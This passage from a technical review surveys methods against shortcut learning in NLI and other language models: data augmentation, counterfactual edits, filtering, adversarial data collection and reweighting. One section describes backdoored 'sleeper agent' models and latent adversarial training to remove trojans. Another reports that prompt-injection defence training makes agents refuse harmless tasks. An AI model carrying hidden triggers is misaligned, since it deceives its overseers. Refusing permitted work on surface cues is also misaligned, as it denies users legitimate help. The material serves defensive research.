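BERT got every subject–object swap in HANS right when 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, were added to its training data, and 53% right with 101 pairs. When Min and colleagues instead scrambled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label, accuracy did not improve, so unusual word order alone was not enough.

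This is some of the best evidence that augmentation can help with cases it doesn't include. Training on swaps alone taught BERT to handle relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which supports the idea that it had the necessary grammar but wasn't using it. But cases that target the subsequence rule improved much less overall, and accuracy on passives was only 13% even with 1,215 swapped pairs. Adding passive sentences instead of swapped pairs left it at 1%. Min and colleagues think BERT may not represent passives well enough for a small amount of augmentation to help.

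The swaps also lowered accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. The best model did about equally well whether the rule was right or wrong, so it had apparently stopped following the rule. However, all these constructions test forms of word overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the model became more or less dependent on other cues.

### When the words do not overlap

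HANS contains only pairs with complete word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined lower levels of overlap. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs, sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
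|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| **80% to under 100%** | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| **40% to under 60%** | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| **Above 0% to under 20%** | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| **None** | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The familiar error of answering "entailment" too often was severe only when word overlap was complete. At low overlap, both models answered "entailment" too rarely, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse word-overlap bias.

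They then tried three remedies that do not add any examples:

- training for 20 passes through the data instead of three
- retraining on examples that a simple word-based model had failed to learn or had forgotten
- using product of experts, with a small, weak model as the teacher

On the half of HANS where overlap misleads, BERT's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 32.6%, 55.9% and 62.2% with the three remedies, respectively. Product of experts also lowered accuracy on the other half from 98.5% to 71.6%. On examples with low overlap, all three treated models performed about as well as the untreated one, so a designer who tested only on HANS would have overestimated how much the remedies reduced reliance on overlap.

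Low accuracy on entailed pairs with little overlap doesn't prove that a model uses low overlap as a cue. These pairs are probably harder, because a model has to match, for example, a couple sitting in the grass to "people" who are "outside". Non-entailed pairs with no words in common are often about different things, which makes them easier. Rajaee and colleagues have some evidence that training contributes to overlap bias in general. When they tested pretrained models on NLI through prompts, without training them on the task, the models showed no preference for either label. A few training examples biased them towards entailment, and balancing the overlap in those examples partly prevented this.

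The study also casts doubt on the common explanation that such remedies work by showing the model counterexamples to the shortcut. The retraining method uses about 66,000 MNLI examples, which include an unusually high share of counterexamples to the overlap rule. Rajaee and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with complete overlap and retrained, but most of the improvement on HANS remained. Removing all non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap gave a similar result. The training must therefore have reduced reliance on overlap in some less direct way, which the study does not identify.

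### Several known biases at once

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, debiased BERT against one cue at a time (word overlap, cues in the hypothesis alone, or sentence length) and tested each model on challenge sets for several cues. The table shows their results for reweighting, with a separate teacher for each cue. The last column shows the results of combining the three debiased models' outputs.

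| Test | Untreated | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HANS** | 63.8% | 69.2% | 65.7% | 56.9% | 72.5% |
| **Misleading patterns in the hypothesis** | 73.9% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| **Misleading words across both sentences** | 65.4% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| **Mismatched sentence lengths** | 82.2% | 82.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
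| **Ordinary MNLI** | 83.5% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 80.3% | 84.5% |

Each treatment helped at least slightly on its own target, but the treatment against overlap reduced accuracy by 3.3 points on misleading hypothesis patterns, and the treatment against length reduced HANS accuracy by 6.9 points. The treatment against hypothesis cues, however, also helped on HANS and on misleading words across both sentences. Many of the other differences are small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could explain them, especially on HANS.

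Liu and colleagues tried treating all three cues in a single model by multiplying the three weights for each training example, but HANS accuracy fell to 54.6%, well below the untreated model. Training three models separately and combining their answers worked better. The combination matched or beat the untreated model on every row of the table except misleading words across both sentences, where it scored half a point lower. This is useful when running several models is practical, but someone still has to identify a cue for each one.

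### Editing the meaning instead of the cue

Counterfactual augmentation changes the part of an example that decides its label, which can avoid the need to identify cues. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs as little as possible so that a different label became correct. The resulting training set of 8,300 pairs contained about 1,670 original pairs and 6,600 edited ones.

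When workers edit only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't predict which label is right. A hypothesis-only model trained on ordinary SNLI scored 69% on the SNLI test, but only 44% after Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on the combined original and edited data. When they trained it on the edited pairs alone, it did worse than always guessing the most common label.

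Training on the combined set also helped a model that read both sentences do better on edited pairs. It scored 67.1%, compared with 55.4% after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs and 64.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs. On unedited test pairs, however, the model trained on the combined set scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

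These results show that the edits weakened hypothesis-only cues and taught the model to handle similar edits. Because the edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, the results aren't evidence that the model would handle other data better.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text than SNLI. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the combined set and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The combined set did better than the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than the ordinary samples, so adding edited pairs helped no more than adding ordinary ones.

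One challenge set adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. RoBERTa did worse on these examples after training on the combined set than on the original pairs alone, even though it had seen nearly five times as many examples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Huang and colleagues also found that minimal edits add less variety than new sentences do. The combined set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary samples. An earlier study had found that editing a pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one. If that holds, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though Huang and colleagues still consider them valuable for testing models.

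### Why incomplete edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a linear model. Each feature is a number that tends to be higher for one label than for the other. An ideal edit moves every core feature to the typical value for the opposite label and leaves the spurious features alone. Each spurious value then appears equally often with both labels in the augmented data, so the spurious features no longer help predict the label and training gives them zero weight, even if nobody knows they exist.

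This only works if the edits change every core feature. Training gives any unedited core feature a weight of zero, just as it does a spurious one. For example, suppose there are four equally informative core features and one spurious feature that is as informative as all four combined. Without augmentation, the model gives each core feature half the weight of the spurious one. If the edits change only one core feature, the model uses only that feature. It then does worse on new data where the spurious feature is pure noise. The average squared difference from the ideal model's output is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without augmentation.

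Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker can make "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the training edits change only verbs, the model is less likely to learn to check numbers.

To test this on real data, they sorted the edits from Kaushik's workers by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy on edited test pairs.

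| Training edits | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed quantifiers | Changed negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (baseline)** | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| **Replaced words** | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| **Inserted words** | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| **Replaced phrases** | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

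Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on changed negations by 14.3 points. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words but lowered it on every other type. Training on replaced phrases generalised better, perhaps because this category is so broad that it overlaps with several others.

The same experiment gave more favourable results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, and accuracy on replaced phrases rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. One likely reason is that only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, so the model could still learn other core features from the rest. However, training on changed negations lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases by two to three points.

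The edits also strengthened the two best-known spurious correlations in NLI. Compared with the original pairs, the counterfactual data had a higher share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and a higher share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% overlap. On MNLI pairs where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the counterfactual data and 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. In Kaushik's experiment, the same edits had made the hypothesis much less informative overall, so a dataset can improve on a broad measure of bias while one of its cues grows stronger.

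### Two lists, both hard to complete

A designer can therefore augment a dataset by editing the cues, which requires a list of shortcuts, or by editing the meaning, which requires a list of core features or at least workers whose edits happen to cover them. The advantage of listing core features is that a designer can work from the task, without studying the flaws of a particular dataset. But in NLI the list would have to include verbs, numbers, negation, word order and almost anything else that can change what a sentence means.

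Even an incomplete second list can be useful. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits in the same way helped less. The edited data beat ordinary SNLI data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, which suggests that workers kept making the same kinds of change. The edited data also helped less with a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edited data and 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with the ordinary data.

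In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and used a language model to rewrite texts with the opposite sentiment. Training on these texts improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of data, and in some settings it worked better than training on counterfactuals written by people. This approach suits sentiment better than NLI, because a rewriter has only one property to reverse, while NLI depends on a relation between two sentences.

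### Filtering out many correlations

A longer list of shortcuts is the other obvious response. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built new versions of SNLI and MNLI that weaken thousands of correlations at once. They assumed that none of the following should predict the label by itself:

- any single word or pair of neighbouring words
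- the length of the hypothesis, or its length relative to the premise
- the overlap between the two sentences
- the answer of a hypothesis-only BERT

For each feature and label, they calculated how far the label's frequency departs from one third, the share expected if the feature were uninformative:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples with the feature, and *p̂* is the share of them with the label. If 60 of 100 examples containing "nobody" were contradictions, *z* would be about 5.7. The filter goes through the data in batches and rejects any example containing one of the features most strongly tied to that example's label in the data accepted so far. It then recalculates the scores.

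Filtering alone would leave too little data, so Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write new sentence pairs. At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs written in the style of SNLI, because GPT-2 had also learned the workers' habits. So they trained it further to avoid the words and patterns that led to rejection, and used a separate NLI model to discard pairs whose labels looked wrong.

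The strictest version filtered the original MNLI pairs and then added only generated pairs that did not reinforce the remaining correlations. Training BERT on this version raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7% on HANS and from 75.9% to 79.2% on pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Its average over the challenge sets that Liu and colleagues had assembled rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, and none of the seven scores in that average fell. This is strong evidence that weakening several known shortcuts need not strengthen another known one if the designer treats them together.

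It also compares well with cruder augmentation. Liu and colleagues had doubled MNLI with automatic edits, such as swapping the premise and hypothesis, replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing the hypothesis. Swapping gave their best average, 73.6%. It raised accuracy from 82.6% to 86.8% on a test made of swapped pairs but did not improve accuracy on HANS. The gap on HANS is less impressive than it looks, though, because Liu's untreated BERT started at 63.8% and Wu's at 53.5%. With paraphrasing, Liu's model reached 66.5%, almost the same as Wu's 66.9%.

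The method still depends on the list of features. Wu and colleagues chose features that earlier work had identified as sources of bias, and most of their tests target the same biases. Accuracy on antonyms also rose, from 85.5% to 89.1%, although no feature on the list represents antonyms directly. But the antonym test pairs differ by only a few words, so a model that relies on word overlap would tend to fail them too. The new MNLI was almost twice as large as the original, which may account for part of the improvement.

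The gains were smaller for stronger models. The average over Liu's challenge sets rose by 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and by 0.9 for RoBERTa-large. But the large model trained on the original MNLI already scored 80.9%, well above BERT's score with the filtered data.

### Editing the input at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model alone and edit its input. Suppose a model grades solutions to mathematics problems and is swayed by a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct." For each new problem, the method creates one copy with each possible opinion, asks the model to grade every copy, and averages the results:

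$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s \, M(\tau(x, s))$$

Here *τ(x, s)* is the input with the opinion changed to *s*, *M* is the model's probability that the solution is correct, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights are fixed, the original opinion cannot affect the answer, because every version of the problem produces the same set of copies.

Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights also rank inputs as well as any method that ignores the shortcut, but the probabilities may be wrong. In their model, as in the additive rule for partial coverage, the shortcut shifts the log-odds by a constant. If a shortcut with two values matched the label 95% of the time in training, the shift is 2.94 in either direction. If the probability based on an input's content alone should be 73%, the prediction would be 98% with one shortcut value and 13% with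 the other, for an average of about 55%.

A second version weights each copy by the probability the language model assigns to its text, which can correct this error in principle. It worked well when the model had been fine-tuned to predict both the text and the label, but often poorly when it had been fine-tuned to predict only the label. The final method, Select-CTTA, uses unlabelled test inputs to check whether these weights look reliable, and weights the copies equally if they don't.

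Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks. The models graded mathematics solutions, with the user's opinion as the shortcut, and told attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The training data had a 95% link between a shortcut value and a label, and the test data reversed that link. The table shows the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

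| Task and fine-tuning | No treatment | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, text and label** | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| **Mathematics, label only** | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| **Occupation, text and label** | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| **Occupation, label only** | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

With unedited inputs, the models ranked most examples in the wrong order. Editing the inputs, without retraining the models, brought three of the four results close to or above those of models trained on balanced data. It also raised the scores of models that had not been fine-tuned on these tasks, from 0.113 to 0.609 on the mathematics task and from 0.762 to 0.792 on the occupation task.

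These are very good results for a known shortcut, but the designer must specify both the shortcut and its possible values. If the editor changes only the user's opinion, every other cue remains in all the copies, so averaging over the copies doesn't reduce the influence of those cues. The experiments did not include a second planted shortcut, so they don't show whether removing the user's opinion would make the models follow another cue more often. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut must be known, and they suggest combining their method with methods for discovering shortcuts.

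## Experiments in which people or programs search for failures

Most of the methods in the previous section need somebody to name a cue or edit the meaning of a sentence. A search for failures may need neither. If workers keep writing sentences that a model gets wrong, some of those sentences will break shortcuts that nobody has identified, and training on them should weaken those shortcuts. This partly answers the case against adversarial training, but the benefit depends on which inputs the search can reach. People can try any text they think of. Programs can also make small changes to the numbers that represent words, or to a model's internal activations.

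### Three rounds of fooling a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gave online workers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the current model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the examples that fooled the model. The researchers then trained a new model on the added data and started another round. The target was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 163,000 training examples, including many that the model got right.

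The models became harder to fool with each round. On Wikipedia passages, confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the workers' examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. The switch from BERT to RoBERTa probably explains part of the first drop. The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER with RoBERTa trained on those three datasets plus ANLI.

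| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| **ANLI, round 1** | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| **ANLI, round 2** | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| **ANLI, round 3** | 22.4% | 44.4% |
| **Ordinary SNLI** | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| **Ordinary MNLI** | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| **Numerical reasoning** | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| **Antonyms** | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| **Negation** | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| **Word overlap** | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The ANLI scores start low because the test sets contain only examples that fooled a model. Training on ANLI raised them considerably without lowering scores on ordinary data. Nie and colleagues write that this training also helped particularly on the last four tests in the table. Their scores support this for numbers and antonyms, but not for negation or word overlap.

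The workers' habits may explain the difference. Of the examples that the researchers analysed, 38% in the first round and 32% in the second involved numbers or quantities, usually dates and ages. Workers had apparently noticed that numbers fooled the models, so many of the new training examples contained numbers. The workers had no particular reason to look for sentences that break the overlap rule.

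Training on one round's failures also did little to prepare a model for the next round. BERT, which was the target only in the first round, scored 28.8% on the third-round test without any ANLI data, 29.3% with the first round added and 33.4% with the first two. Guessing would have scored 33%. Adding the third round's own training data raised the score to 46.1%. The design partly explains these results, since workers had kept searching until they fooled models trained on the earlier rounds.

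The workers also left new cues in the data. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI tests, so the old cues no longer helped. But one trained on all the data, including ANLI, scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. In the last two rounds, this was within three points of the model that also read the passage. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are so hard that reading the passage barely helps, and they acknowledge that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses. A search aimed at one model's shortcuts can therefore produce training data with new shortcuts.

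### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write either adversarial or ordinary questions. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions with answers in the text. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered incorrectly, and a second for each question that ELECTRA, a similar pretrained model, answered incorrectly. A third group worked without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and together wrote more than 150,000 questions.

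The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those two. The second included two random questions from the same group of workers, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included two random questions from the group that worked without a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

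| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier adversarial questions, aimed at RoBERTa** | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| **DROP** | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| **SQuAD** | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| **NewsQA** | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| **SearchQA** | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| **BioASQ** | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Kaushik and colleagues compared training on adversarial questions with training on ordinary ones, using 12 existing datasets as tests. With RoBERTa, adversarial questions helped on two test sets that other researchers had also built adversarially, but hurt on four others. With BERT, ordinary questions worked significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets, and by more than 10 points on six. Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones reduced the disadvantage of adversarial questions on many datasets, but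 still gave them no clear overall advantage.

Successful attacks were usually worse training data than a random sample of attempts. One likely reason is that they covered fewer kinds of question. In held-out sets of the same size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often.

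Because assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that adversarial collection does not improve robustness in general. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the 12 datasets differ from the training data in subject, length and style as well as in their cues. The losses could come from the unusual mix of questions, even if no shortcut grew stronger.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

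A few rounds of adversarial data collection may not be enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI collection, using only ten paragraphs as premises to keep the cost down. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses, and the researchers retrained RoBERTa on everything collected so far. Two other groups wrote the same number of hypotheses, one against a model that never changed and one without a model. To compare the results, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool a model.

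During the first four rounds, the ordinary data, collected without a model, worked best. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the changing adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. A different model, ALBERT, also did better with the adversarial data, scoring 85.8% instead of 83.1%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

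This is the best result for human search, because the test was not adversarial and the comparison controlled for the number of examples written. The adversarial data also had weaker cues than the ordinary data. A hypothesis-only model got 69.7% of held-out labels right in the adversarial data and 75.4% in the ordinary data. Among pairs with more than 90% word overlap, 47.3% of the adversarial pairs and 54.2% of the ordinary pairs were labeled entailment.

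But the improvement did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and MNLI, the models trained on all three kinds of data did about as well as the model Wallace and colleagues started with. That model had already trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and new data with weaker cues did not make it unlearn the shortcuts it had learned from those datasets. The experiment doesn't rule out that a search over many thousands of premises would do better.

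### Rare failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to remove failures that ordinary testing would almost never find. They trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, and to reject the next sentence if it introduced a physical injury. The first version learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Three rounds of attacks followed:

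- contractors wrote about 1,500 examples that they believed to be injurious and the classifier accepted, although labellers judged only 46% of them injurious
- a language model paraphrased such examples, which added about 12,500
- contractors wrote another 4,900 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements

The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement. Training on all three kinds of attack roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifiers also became somewhat more robust to kinds of attack they had not yet been trained on.

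The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is evidence against the idea that fixing some failures usually creates others. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. However, they did not track individual shortcuts, so the classifier could have come to rely more on a particular cue without changing this overall result.

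An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. On about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 were injurious, all four versions of the classifier missed two or three injuries. They missed so few partly because they rejected examples readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Small changes to word vectors

Programs can search much faster than people, but usually in a smaller space. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Unlike words, these numbers can change in small steps, so a program can calculate which small shift raises the loss most. Training on such shifts is the closest text equivalent of Mądry and colleagues' pixel-based adversarial training.

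Most of the shortcuts in this report involve changes that small shifts in the numbers at existing positions don't cover. Inserting "not" adds a word, and turning an active sentence into a passive one reorders several. In the doctor and actor example, a slightly shifted "doctor" in the hypothesis still resembles the "doctor" in the premise more than it resembles most other words. A model can therefore become robust to these shifts by matching words a little more loosely, still without using who paid whom.

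Training against small changes can even make a model rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove this for linear regression. If an attacker can change the input *x* by at most *ε* in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the worst squared error for a model with weights *θ* is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \langle \theta, x+\delta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - \langle \theta, x\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

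The first term on the right is the error without an attack, and the second is the most error the attacker can add. The attacker can add less when the weights have a smaller norm, and one way to reduce the norm is to spread the weight over several features that carry similar information.

In an invented example, the target equals the core feature exactly, and a spurious feature equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attack, weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one give no error. With *ε* = 0.5, an attacker can shift this model's prediction by 0.5, so the worst-case squared error is 0.25. Weights of ½ on each feature add a little error from the noise, but they limit the shift to about 0.35 and reduce the average worst-case squared error to about 0.16. Adversarial training therefore splits the weight between the two features. If the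 spurious feature later reverses its sign, the features' contributions nearly cancel and the prediction is close to zero whatever the target is, while a model that used only the core feature would still be correct.

Whether sharing the weight helps depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to 0.5, sharing the weight does not help in this example, because the attacker can change both features at once. It helps only when the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the core one, so that the same change matters less.

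Moayeri and colleagues also examined 20 image classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially, ten with a Euclidean limit on the attack's changes to an image and ten with a per-pixel limit. On a test with birds pasted onto land or water, all ten Euclidean classifiers and six of the ten per-pixel ones lost more accuracy from misleading backgrounds than ordinarily trained classifiers did. In another test, replacing the backgrounds of everyday images with random ones lowered the accuracy of one ordinarily trained network by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of its counterpart trained against the strongest Euclidean attacks by 18.9%.

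These results show that robustness to small changes and robustness to shortcuts are different goals, and that improving the first can reduce the second. However, the results concern pictures, in which backgrounds are an unusually large and redundant cue, so they do not establish that training on shifted word embeddings has the same effect.

### Planted triggers and internal activations

A *trojan* is a shortcut that someone deliberately plants by adding training examples that link a trigger, such as a keyword, to a chosen response. Trojans are close to a worst case for a search because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and ordinary text may never contain it. Natural shortcuts are easier to find in this respect because they rely on features such as negation and word overlap, which are common in ordinary text.

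In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied language models with planted behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. Adversarial training without the trigger failed to remove the behaviour and in one case entrenched it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) cite this study in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, where they looked for a method that could remove such planted behaviour, called a trojan, without knowing its trigger.

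Their method, *latent adversarial training*, moves the attack inside the model. Let *f* be the model's first layers and *g* the remaining ones. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The program no longer needs to find the trigger. It changes the activations that *f* produces, which may put the model into a state similar to the one the trigger would cause. If so, training can weaken the unwanted response even though the trigger never appears. Some of the states reached this way correspond to no possible input, so some of the training may go into failures that could never occur.

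Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model, trained it further on clean data, and measured the trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to the triggers. In an image classifier, latent attacks improved this trade-off 68% more than pixel attacks when the triggers were added patches, but only 1.5% more when the triggers were natural features of the pictures. In DeBERTa, trained on the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, latent attacks had an advantage of about 1% over attacks on word embeddings.

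In Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, latent attacks removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks when the later training used one dataset, and worse when it used another. In some configurations, both methods made the model more susceptible to its triggers. Random changes to the activations did too, which suggests that the adversary was not the only cause.

Latent attacks can therefore weaken a shortcut that the training procedure has no information about, so they are an exception to the rule that somebody has to name the shortcut. But the researchers used information that a developer would lack if the shortcut were unknown. They chose the layer to attack partly by measuring robustness, and they judged the methods by the best trade-offs among many runs. Without knowing the triggers, a developer could not tell whether a run had removed a trojan or entrenched it.

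Targeted latent adversarial training, a later version described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours. Developers have to specify the behaviour they want to prevent, but not the inputs that cause it. This is a reasonable compromise when the harmful response is easy to recognise. The method would be harder to apply to NLI, where a shortcut produces an ordinary but incorrect label.

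### Shortcuts learned from defence training

A model trained on a collection of attacks can learn their surface cues. Li and Zhao (2026) tested this in *The Autonomy Tax* with language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Developers train these models to ignore hostile instructions hidden in the material the agents read. The training data pair harmless examples with attacks, so a model could learn to react to words or formats common in attacks without judging whether a text is hostile.

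On 97 harmless tasks, versions of Llama 3 and Mistral without defence training took a valid first step about 97% of the time. Two defence methods reduced this to about 23% and 53%, before the agents had read any outside material. The share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 80.4% and 63.9% for Llama 3, and from 50.5% to 14.4% and 1.0% for Mistral. A third defence, applied to a slightly newer Llama model, left 94.8% of first steps valid and barely affected completion, so defence training does not always cause this damage.

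Invalid first steps could also mean that the training had damaged the models' ability to use tools rather than taught them a shortcut. Clearer evidence comes from 61 harmless technical texts that contained security vocabulary. Llama 3 refused none of them before defence training, but it refused 70.5% after training with the first method and 24.6% after training with the second. These two versions also recognised fewer attacks in a separate part of the test. Li and Zhao had selected difficult examples to expose such failures, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but false alarms and missed attacks would both be expected if the models relied on vocabulary.

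### What an empty search shows

A search can remove only the failures that it finds and that somebody labels correctly. When the search stops finding failures, the model may have none left, or the remaining ones may lie outside the space searched.

Random sampling puts an upper limit on how common failures are. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate. If 100,000 samples contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. The limit no longer applies when new inputs stop resembling the sample, which is when a shortcut fails.

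An adversarial search finds failures much faster but gives no comparable limit, because nobody knows how likely the searchers were to find a failure if one existed. The contractors who attacked Ziegler's final classifier mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a death, but worse failures remained. Researchers on the same team, using the same tool with different ideas about where to look, got the classifier to accept sentences that described injuries directly.

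## Benchmark tests of methods that are not told the shortcut

A developer can train a deliberately weak model, see which training examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight when training the main model. This doesn't require people to look for a model's failures, name a cue or write new examples. The weak model may be small, trained on little data or stopped early in training. The methods in this section assume that such a model learns shortcuts before it learns the task. If so, its confident correct answers come mostly from shortcuts, and many of its errors are counterexamples to them.

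### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version. Suppose there are 1,000 training pairs, half of them entailed, and word overlap gives the right label for 900 of them. The method has three steps:

1. Train a first model and stop early. Suppose it gets 80 of the 100 pairs wrong where overlap misleads, and 20 of the other 900.
2. Collect the 100 errors. Overlap misleads in 80% of them, compared with 10% of the whole dataset.
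3. Train a new model on data in which each of these errors appears ten times and every other pair once.

The new training set has 820 pairs on which overlap predicts the wrong label (80 × 10 + 20) and 1,080 on which it predicts the right one (20 × 10 + 880). Overlap is now right only 57% of the time, and its contribution in the additive model falls from 2.20 to 0.28.

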